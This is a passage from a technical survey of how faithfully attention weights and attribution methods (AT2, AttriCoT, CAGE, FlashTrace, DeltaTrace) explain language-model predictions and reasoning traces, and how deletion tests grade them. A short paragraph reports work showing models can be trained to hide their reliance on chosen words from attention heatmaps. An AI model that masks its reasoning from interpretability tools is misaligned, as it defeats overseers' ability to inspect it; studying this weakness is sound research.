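Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set one weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they still summed to one, and reran the output layer. (Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that the output layer had never seen in training.)

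In some of the models tested, the final attention layer weights whole sentences, so the experiment is loosely similar to deleting a reasoning step. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but it changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the class. One likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

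They then removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. This is evidence that the items with the largest weights are often not the smallest set that the prediction depends on.

The share of words that had to be removed before the class changed depended heavily on the encoder. It was often large with a recurrent encoder, much smaller when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and smaller still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. So part of the problem with using attention to rank words comes from the layers before it, which spread the content of a few informative words over many positions.

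### Why altered weights do not settle the matter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the argument based on altered weights. The film reviews in these experiments average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each one to a single number, so many sets of weights can give the same result.

For example, let $c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ be what word $t$ would contribute at full weight, and suppose three words have contributions of 3, 3 and 0. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 2.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the first two words are independent evidence for the same class, each heatmap gives a correct but incomplete explanation. But if the second hidden state contributes 3 only because the encoder copied the first word's content into it, the prediction relies on the first word under both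 sets of weights, and the heatmap that highlights the second word is misleading. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it changes only the weights, not the words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that Jain and Wallace set the attention weights independently of the part of the model that computes them. The search found a separate set of weights for each text, but it didn't produce a model that would assign those weights.

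They proposed several better controls. One was to train a classifier with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, it did almost as well as the one with learned attention (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942). Altering the weights proves little there, because the task hardly needs attention. Another control was to retrain the ordinary model from different random starting points. For notes from patients without diabetes, this alone produced very different weights, so it is unsurprising that a deliberate search could do the same. (That is hardly a recommendation for drawing heatmaps of those notes, though.)

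They then trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while pushing its attention away from the original's. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the new one. TVD measures how far apart the predictions are, KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This partly worked. On four datasets, the new models classified about as well as the originals, with attention that differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale that ends at 0.69. The weights are therefore easy to manipulate, but less so than the search on single texts had suggested.

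Finally, they tested whether the attention weights were useful in another model. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately, with its attention weights fixed in advance. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
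| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the altered ones did much worse on three of the four. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful to a new classifier even if the old model didn't rely on it, and this test doesn't measure what the old model does when the word is missing.

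Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubt that the trained imitation shows much in either direction. Copying the original's predictions, including its mistakes, may push the new model toward the same patterns in the data. And when its attention does differ, one can't tell whether it has found another good explanation or a bad one. They trace the underlying problem to the hidden states. A classifier has no incentive to remember which word stood at each position, so they add one, for example by penalising the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and its word's embedding $e_t$:

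$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They conclude that changes like this can make attention a more faithful guide to recurrent classifiers.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that models can be trained to put very little attention on a chosen set of words while staying within 2% of their original accuracy. This worked for both classifiers and models that generate sequences. A pale cell in an attention heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored a word, especially if someone had a reason to hide that word's influence.

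### The case for input attribution

By 2020, the argument had become partly about what people wanted from attention. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe that the usual goal is to tell a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. They see no reason to use attention for this, since gradients, integrated gradients and deletion exist for that purpose. Those methods cover the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the vectors already mix several words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

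Attention saves computation, but Bastings and Filippova consider one extra backward pass a small addition. That was reasonable for classifiers with one output. The extra computation is harder to dismiss for a trace of 144 steps, which needs a separate backward pass for every row of its heatmap.

They admit that input attribution also has problems, because deleting words creates unnatural text and a list of word scores can't describe how words interact. Their argument shows that attention is the less direct tool for this goal, but not that any particular alternative is accurate.

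### What carries over to language models

The figures from these studies are weak evidence about large language models, partly because the classifiers depend less on attention. A BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" to "was" without attention, but a transformer can move information between positions only through attention. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that equal weights badly damage a translation model, whereas random weights hardly affect text classification.

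Attention may also be harder to alter on more demanding tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention on either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. This single failure is weak evidence, since a better method might have succeeded.

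The mixing problem also applies to language models and probably gets worse with depth, because every layer mixes information between tokens again. Changing a single attention weight also becomes less informative, since other heads can carry the same information and a change in an early layer alters everything computed after it.

Serrano and Smith counted changes in the predicted class, but they note that almost anything might change a language model's next word, so language models also need a different measure of success. A more useful experiment is to block all attention to a piece of text, in every head and layer, and measure how far the probability of the original output falls. Bogdan and colleagues did this to measure the effect of one sentence in a trace on another. If attention weights can predict the result of such a block, they are useful as importance scores, even if other weights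 could have produced the same output.

### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their learned combination of attention weights AT2 (Attribution with Attention). It is based on the observation that attention heads have different functions. In one example, the model is given a football report and generates a statement that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attends strongly to the lengths of his three field goals (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. A plain average of the attention weights would count all three heads equally.

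AT2 gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the source receives from the output in that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and, for each one, block a random half or so of the tokens 32 times. Each time, they record the probability of the original output on the $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ scale. They then choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with these measurements.

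Suppose, using invented numbers, that the answer in the baker problem attends to S1 (the plan) and S3 (the calculation) through two heads. The first head gives S1 a weight of 0.1 and S3 a weight of 0.6. The second attends mostly to the start of the trace, so it gives S1 0.7 and S3 0.1. The plain average is 0.40 for S1 and 0.35 for S3, which makes the plan look more important than the calculation. If blocking experiments lead to coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.05 for the second, the weighted sums are 0.125 for S1 and 0.545 for S3.

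Cohen-Wang and colleagues score thoughts by treating each sentence of the trace as a source and a sentence of the final response as the output. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using opinion questions about global issues and reading questions that require arithmetic. One measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources. AT2 did better than plain attention averages and gradient size for both context and thoughts. It was about as accurate as a surrogate fitted separately to each example using a substantial number of removals, even for a model whose plain attention averages were poor. Coefficients learned from general reasoning problems worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences.

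This is much better evidence for attention than anything in the earlier debate, because the test compares scores with measured effects on a large generative model. It also suggests that some heads carry more of the information than others, which explains how the critics could be right about plain averages even though attention is useful.

AT2's training objective rewards correlation, so its scores rank removals by their effect but don't predict how much the probability will fall. AT2 also measures only fixed-text effects, so a plan like S1 could still score close to zero. The coefficients describe one trained model, and if someone trained it further to hide its use of certain words, the old coefficients might well miss that use.

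### Predicting the effect of image regions

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. The method splits the image into regions, usually 16 to 128, by grouping patches that a separate vision model represents similarly. For each reasoning step, it predicts how much less likely the step's words would be if the model couldn't attend to a given region. This covers one part of the prompt's influence on the step.

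As in AT2, the predictor has one coefficient per attention head. Kang and colleagues fit it to 32 random combinations of blocked regions for each of 2,000 examples. That takes about four and a half hours on one GPU. Afterwards, the predictor can produce scores while the model is still generating text.

The table shows how well several methods predicted the effects of random blocks for one of the four models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The correlations are averages over five kinds of task. AttnLRP is a method that passes scores backward through the network.

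| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Gradient of the output | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.72 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31, probably because they are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of regions left visible, as does the probability of the original text. Plain attention is only 0.09 above that baseline, while the learned combination is 0.41 above it. A second model gave similar results, with scores of 0.41 for plain attention and 0.70 for the learned combination.

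Kang and colleagues trained their predictor only on features from examples that the model answered correctly. Someone using it to debug a wrong answer would be applying it to a kind of example it wasn't trained on, and the relationship between attention and what the model relies on may be different when the reasoning has gone wrong.

### Whether a score has the right sign

A token can matter by making the output less likely. In the baker problem, the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is 20" may receive a lot of attention while lowering the probability of 18. Raw attention weights can't show whether a token raises or lowers the probability of an answer, because they are never negative.

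Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test for this. They take the token with the largest score in absolute value, $x^*$, remove it and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If a token's score is positive, removing the token should lower the confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive too. If the signs differ, the explanation fails for that input. The results are averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask.

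The table shows how often the top score had the wrong sign on business reviews, news topics and questions about images.

| Score | Reviews | News | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying by the full gradient nearly eliminates the errors. Liu and colleagues emphasise that gradients can identify negative effects, but the second row suggests that the size of the gradient also helps. The scores in that row, like raw attention, are never negative, yet they fail much less often. The size of the gradient must therefore change which token scores highest, often to one that supports the prediction.

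No method passed the test in every setting. Integrated gradients had the wrong sign in 4% of cases for one model and 23% for another, and errors became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. The test checks only the highest-scoring token, so a method can pass and still give other tokens the wrong sign. Most of the models were small by current standards. Still, the test detects a weakness that other measures miss. Some scores that did well on standard deletion tests had the wrong sign for the highest-scoring token about 40% of the time.

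AT2 scores can be negative, unlike plain attention weights, because AT2 can give a head a negative coefficient. But each head keeps the same coefficient for every text, so a head that attends equally to a helpful hint and a misleading one adds the same amount to both hints' scores.

### Steering internal features

SHAP scores can be positive or negative, so in principle they can show whether something raises or lowers an output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea.

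They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they steered the language model by increasing one feature at a time in its seventh layer, and measured the effect as the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its steering effect. With a small neural network as the probe, the correlation was 0.279. Both were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant. So the scores contained some information about which features had large effects, but the study didn't establish that they predicted the direction of those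 effects.

Part of the explanation may lie in how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores. For a linear probe, the average SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average value in the test reviews and $\mu_j$ is its average in the reference reviews. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely a matter of chance. Suppose the weight is +2 and the reference average is 0.50. A test average of 0.51 gives a score of +0.02, and a test average of 0.49 gives −0.02. Increasing the feature would raise the probe's output in both cases. The probe's raw weights avoid this problem, and they did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

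Scoring each review separately helps, but doesn't remove the mismatch. If a feature with a positive weight is absent from a review, its SHAP score is negative, because its absence lowers the output relative to the reference. Steering adds the feature and raises the output, so the effect has the opposite sign to the score. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their sign test by removing something that is present, which is closer to the comparison an attribution score describes. When Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise removed features that were active in individual reviews, the scores for those reviews correlated with the direction of the effect at 0.144 and 0.094, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores.

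The test also compares SHAP values for one model, the probe, with steering effects in another, GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word, so the weak correlations are not purely a failure of SHAP. They also concern internal features in one small model, not steps in a reasoning trace.

With the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated with the size of the steering effects above 0.28. When two heatmaps highlight the same steps, it may only be because their methods make similar assumptions.

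## Deletion tests on reasoning traces

Two heatmaps can agree for reasons unrelated to the model, so researchers usually grade a map against the model's behaviour. The standard method is a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored parts of the text first and measures how far the probability of the original output falls. If the map correctly identifies what the model relies on, the probability should fall early.

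### How the test works

Suppose the baker prompt has a fourth sentence, P4: "The bakery opened in 1998." We keep the model's original response word for word throughout. We remove the prompt sentence with the highest score, run the model on the remaining text and record the probability it assigns to the original response. Then we also remove the sentence with the next highest score, and continue until the prompt is empty. Finally, we rescale the results so that the full prompt gives 1 and the empty prompt gives 0. The table shows invented results for two maps.

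| Order of removal | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: P2, P1, P3, P4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Map B: P4, P2, P1, P3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |

The area under this curve is the RISE score, named after the image-explanation method that introduced it. Lower is better, and map A scores lower because it ranks the irrelevant sentence last.

RISE uses only the order of the scores. Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) also checks their sizes. At each step, it compares the remaining probability with the share of the total score still in the text, and adds the difference to the curve. Suppose map A gives P2, P1, P3 and P4 scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. After one removal, half the score and half the probability remain, and the two match at every later step too, so MAS equals RISE at 0.30. With scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the order and the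 RISE score would be the same, but MAS would be 0.465. (This follows the definition in Liang and colleagues. The formula that Pan and colleagues print uses the share already removed, which would penalise the scores that match best.)

Wei and colleagues plot the fall in log probability instead of the probability that remains, so a higher area under their perturbation curve (AUPC) is better. They stop after removing 20% of the earlier text.

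Details of the test affect which maps score well. Liang and colleagues' version removes the prompt tokens in 20 stages and records the lowest probability so far at each stage, so probabilities of 1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 would be recorded as 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A removal that merely disrupts the model can therefore improve the score at later stages, even if the probability recovers.

CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace remove only parts of the prompt in their tests, so their results are evidence about the links from the prompt to the response but don't directly show whether one step relies on another. Wei and colleagues also remove steps, so their test covers all three links.

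### AttriCoT

AttriCoT divides the text into $S$ prompt units $x_1, \ldots, x_S$ and $T$ output units $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. A prompt unit is a sentence in a maths problem or a line in a multiple-choice question. An output unit is usually a paragraph of the reasoning or the final answer, and Wei and colleagues merge neighbouring paragraphs if a trace has more than 100. Let $L_t$ be the average log probability of the tokens in output unit $t$. AttriCoT models it as

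$$L_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + u_t$$

where $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, $\gamma_t$ is the predicted value with no earlier text at all, and $u_t$ is the part that the model leaves unexplained. Each $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the score of a prompt unit for a later output unit, and each $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the score of an earlier output unit for a later one.

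AttriCoT finds the scores by leave-one-out. It removes each unit in turn, closes the gap and rescores every later unit in one pass. It then fits one regression per output unit, ignoring the run in which that unit was missing. The removals take $S + T$ forward passes, plus one for the original text if its probabilities were not saved. The baker problem has three prompt units and five output units, so eight removals fill all 25 cells of the heatmap.

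Wei and colleagues call these structural equations, a term from causal modelling. In most structural models, the result of one equation feeds into the next, so one can calculate the later effects of a change. That isn't possible here, because each equation returns a log probability, while the later equations take as input only whether a unit is present. The equations can't predict what the model would have written after a removal, so the scores are direct effects.

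The table shows the results for DS-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the school-level maths problems of GSM8K.

| Method | AUPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT with extra removals of pairs | 219 |
| AttriCoT | 217 |
| Sentence masking, without a log transform | 182 |
| Sentence masking, with a log transform | 169 |
| Language models asked to rank the units | 95 to 154 |
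| Changing attention in one layer | 87 to 111 |

Sentence masking is the method *Thought Anchors* used to make its attention-blocking grid, but Wei and colleagues adapted it to remove the same units as AttriCoT. For the prompted rankings, they asked a language model which earlier units mattered most for a given unit. They tried the reasoning model itself, a related model without the reasoning training, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The prompted models did much worse, even when the prompt included an example of AttriCoT's rankings. This fits the earlier evidence that one can't tell which steps matter by reading them.

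The attention variants save computation by setting a unit's attention weights in one layer to zero and passing the result through a small network to the output. They were competitive with the weaker prompted rankings.

Wei and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with four models on five datasets: GSM8K, harder maths problems, PhD-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). AttriCoT beat the better version of sentence masking in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, where AttriCoT scored 291.7 and sentence masking scored 292.4. AttriCoT led by at most 4% on the logic puzzles and by 12% to 21% on the science questions.

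Removing pairs of units as well doubled the computation but raised the score by about 1% at most. In principle, removing pairs should help when two units restate the same result. But AttriCoT samples only 100 of the 4,950 pairs in a text of 100 units, so any particular pair has about a 2% chance of being selected.

The results tables show that AttriCoT beats the other methods, but they don't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how far above chance the weaker methods are.

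### Scores for CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

Walker and Ewetz tested whether CAGE, which traces importance back through the reasoning steps, does better than scoring the prompt directly. They used five sources of base scores, four models, three datasets and two metrics, RISE and MAS. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 16% on simple maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets, MoreHopQA and a task in which the model lists facts from its prompt.

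The size of the gain varied a lot with the base scores, as these RISE results for Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA show.

| Base scores | Direct | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Masking a sentence, change over whole vocabulary | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| Masking a sentence, change in written words | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| ReAGent (replacing text with plausible alternatives) | 0.307 | 0.233 |

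The last two rows improve by about a quarter, while attention times integrated gradients improves by only 4%. This is probably because the finished steps already contain the results, as in the baker problem, so direct scores based on removal may be close to zero for several important sentences. The order of those sentences is then mostly noise, so tracing through the steps can correct a lot.

FlashTrace's deletion scores give less support to tracing. On the same dataset, also with a Qwen 3 8B model, Pan and colleagues measured a RISE score of 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. MAS was 0.209 without recursion, 0.205 with one hop and 0.209 with three. These numbers don't support their claim that one hop "significantly improves faithfulness".

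FlashTrace beat most of the older methods, though sometimes by very little. On competition maths problems (MATH), its RISE score was 0.348, and the other five methods ranged from 0.354 to 0.388. On MoreHopQA, it scored 0.128 and the next best scored 0.146.

Two features of the comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues had them explain only the final answer, but graded them on the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. To save computation, they also ran the removal-based methods on whole sentences and gave every token in a sentence the same score, while the test removed individual tokens. A method that scores tokens separately can rank a number above the words around it, but the removal-based methods, run this way, could not.

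Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on 13 tasks. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lower (better) RISE score on ten. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which were retrieval tasks where the model must look up several keys hidden in a long text.

| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieval of 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 |
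| Retrieval of 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieval of 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 |

With Qwen3.5-9B, a model that combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace won nine tasks on RISE and twelve on MAS. On RISE, it lost the same three retrieval tasks and the longest variable-tracking task. Yet with both models, DeltaTrace ranked more of the relevant hidden sentences near the top on all three retrieval tasks. So either it was better at finding the evidence and the deletion test didn't detect this, or the model was relying on something other than the sentences that contain the evidence.

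### Grading deletions with deletions

AttriCoT computes its scores by removing units, which is also how the test evaluates them. At the first removal, other methods can at best tie with AttriCoT, because its top-ranked unit is by definition the one whose removal lowers the probability most. In short texts, the first removal may be the only one. The baker's answer has seven units before it, and 20% of seven is 1.4, so the test would stop after one removal.

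The later removals are a fairer test because they delete combinations of units that AttriCoT never tried, up to 12 at once when there are 60 earlier units. If the guaranteed first place explained the whole result, AttriCoT's lead should shrink in long traces. The lead nearly disappears on the logic puzzles, but it is large on the science questions, whose traces are also among the longest. So the circularity is real, but it probably doesn't explain most of the lead.

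The win over sentence masking has another explanation. In this comparison, both methods remove the same units in the same number of passes and differ only in what they record. AttriCoT records the fall in the log probability of the words in the trace, the same quantity the test measures. Sentence masking records how much the model's whole probability distribution changes. That includes changes among words the model didn't write, and it is never negative, so a unit can rank highly even if removing it makes the written words more likely. AttriCoT's 19 wins show that its measure suits this test better, but they don't show that sentence masking measures the change in the distribution incorrectly.

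DeltaTrace matches its deletion test even more closely, because both use the same stored response, end-of-sequence filler and two endpoints. FlashTrace lacked this advantage because it starts from the answer and scores vectors inside the model.

Some evidence suggests that deletion tests favour deletion methods in general. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compared deletion tests with a check of whether a model gives matching words similar scores in different languages. Methods based on changing the input looked better under the deletion tests than under the cross-language check. The paper attributes this to unnatural inputs, and also finds that they blur the differences between methods. Across methods, the deletion scores had standard deviations of only 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the cross-language check, though the measures use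 different scales, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The cross-language check also has a weakness, which *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, in that it assumes the model treats the languages alike.

Using the same filler token for scoring and testing seems to matter less than one might expect. Walker and Ewetz use end-of-sequence tokens in both their sentence-masking scores and their test, whereas ReAGent replaces text with another model's suggestions, yet the two methods did about equally well in the table above (0.305 and 0.307). Removal-based scores are also not always better than gradient-based ones. On the maths problems, integrated gradients did much worse than masking for Llama 3 8B (0.429 against 0.285) but better for the 3B version (0.257 against 0.289).

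Most of this objection does not apply to the comparison between CAGE and direct scoring. Both start from the same base scores, so any advantage from using the same filler or removal method as the test applies to both.

### Text the model would never see

Text with tokens deleted is unlike the text a model learned from. If the model's probability estimates collapse, we can't tell whether the deletion removed information it relied on or just made the text unfamiliar. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this problem might arise. They counted a film review as unnatural if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of untouched reviews. Then they altered the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method scored highest. The table shows the percentage of altered reviews that counted as unnatural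 for an instruction-tuned model with two billion parameters.

| Change to the top-scored tokens | Chosen by gradient size | Chosen by single-token removal | Chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Blocking attention to them | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Replacing them with a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Having another model rewrite them | 1.4 to 8.3 | 1.3 to 10.9 | 1.7 to 6.4 |

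The first row is particularly awkward for deletion tests because the amount of damage depends on the method being tested. A method can get a steep curve by picking tokens that the grammar depends on. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) makes the related point that removing top-scored tokens one after another can closely resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for small changes that break a model. A steep fall shows that the model relies on those tokens in the sense that deleting them changes the output, but this is of little use to someone who wants to know what would happen if the tokens had different content.

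When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned the model to classify reviews, almost none of the altered texts counted as unnatural. The problem therefore seems worse for general-purpose models, the kind that write reasoning traces.

To address this, they have an editor model rewrite the top-scored tokens so that the review supports the opposite label. They start with 10% of the tokens and add more until the classification changes or half the tokens have been replaced. The better the attribution method, the fewer tokens the editor should need to change. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, while deletion, masking and attention blocking produced rankings that agreed poorly. This is good evidence that a ranking from one kind of deletion may not hold for another. The agreement among the editors counts for less because all three learned to edit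 from the same kind of training examples.

The attribution methods also lost much of their apparent advantage. On short film reviews, with one of the editors, the best method needed to mask 40.8% of the tokens on average, compared with 44.8% for random scores. On news topics, no method consistently beat random. Integrated gradients did no better than random on the short reviews, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points along its path, far fewer than the method's inventors recommend.

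They tested classification only, and natural replacements are harder to make in a reasoning trace because a fluent replacement can contradict later steps if those stay the same. If an editor changes S2 to "4 × 14 = 56", the sentence is fluent, but S3 still begins "48 − 30", so the trace contradicts itself.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on text with the same parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* lists three drawbacks: retraining takes a lot of computation, the retrained model is not the one in use, and it may learn to rely on redundant text, which makes a good explanation look worse than it is.

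### Removing tokens by degrees

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose a softer test that randomly masks part of a token's vector instead of removing the token. The amount masked depends on the token's score, so the test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a later version of this test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A method with generally high scores keeps more text, so it looks better at identifying the text that suffices for the output. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 of three tokens on average, while scores of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01, which have the same proportions, keep only 0.15. On long film reviews, random scores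 kept 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for most real methods, and ranked second out of eight.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They then repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. With the correction, random scores came last on average for both models in the test of which tokens suffice. But in the test that removes important tokens, which is closer to an ordinary deletion test, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. The corrected test also masks whole token vectors, so the model still receives unnatural input.

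*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing deletion results only when the perturbations are identical. Doing so makes a comparison fair within one test, but it doesn't help us choose between two tests that rank attribution methods differently.

### Redundant steps and where the test stops

A deletion test removes several pieces of text together, so it can reveal a mistake in a leave-one-out ranking. In the earlier example, steps A and B both state the result, and step C confirms the format of the answer. Leave-one-out ranks C first, and Shapley values rank it last. The table shows how the probability of the answer falls when steps are deleted in the order of each ranking.

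| Order of removal | None | 1 | 2 | All 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: C, A, B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Shapley: A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The Shapley order does better than leave-one-out over the full test, but worse if the test stops after one removal. AttriCoT's test stops after removing 20% of the earlier units, which may favour a method that finds individually important steps over one that finds redundant groups. Stopping early is well justified, though, because the text becomes less natural as more of it is removed.

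The deletion test may show little difference between good and bad maps when a trace contains many checks and restatements. If five of the 20 units before the answer restate the result, the test removes at most four of them, and the model can still copy the answer from one that remains. Even a perfect map would then get a flat curve.

### Later text that stays fixed

All these tests rescore text the model has already written, so a map that correctly showed total effects could do badly on them. Such a map might rank S1, the plan, near the top for the answer, but removing S1 from the finished baker trace leaves the probability of 18 almost unchanged.

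Grading the whole response helps a little, because the test also measures how the prompt affected the reasoning. But it still can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route. A method can also do well on this test by adding up the direct links from the prompt to every part of the response, as DeltaTrace in effect does. That may be why extra hops didn't improve FlashTrace's scores, and if so, this test is a poor way to find out whether tracing works.

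The same problem affects CAGE's perfect record. Walker and Ewetz say only that the test measures the probability of the original output. If that output includes the reasoning, direct scoring of the final sentence was bound to do poorly, because it leaves out how the prompt affected the earlier steps. A stronger baseline would add up the direct scores for the whole response.

### How much of each ranking holds up

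AttriCoT's lead over prompted models and attention shortcuts is the most convincing result. On GSM8K, it beat the best prompted ranking by 41% for DS-Qwen-14B and by more for the other three models. The advantage at the first removal probably can't explain gaps that large. To find which units of a finished trace support the words of a later unit, removing units one at a time works much better than asking a model. AttriCoT's lead over sentence masking is much weaker evidence, since only AttriCoT recorded the quantity the test measures.

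CAGE outperforms direct scoring consistently enough that some of its advantage is probably real, especially for scores based on removing sentences. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from following the right paths, given the choice of baseline and FlashTrace's flat results.

DeltaTrace is better than FlashTrace at predicting what happens to a stored response when end-of-sequence tokens replace parts of the prompt, except when the model has to retrieve several keys. It leads by 33% on MATH and 45% on MoreHopQA. But these scores come from one kind of perturbation, which matches DeltaTrace's own calculation, and the rankings in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments changed with the kind of perturbation. The order of the two methods could well change if the test replaced facts in the prompt with different facts.

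## Tests with planted evidence

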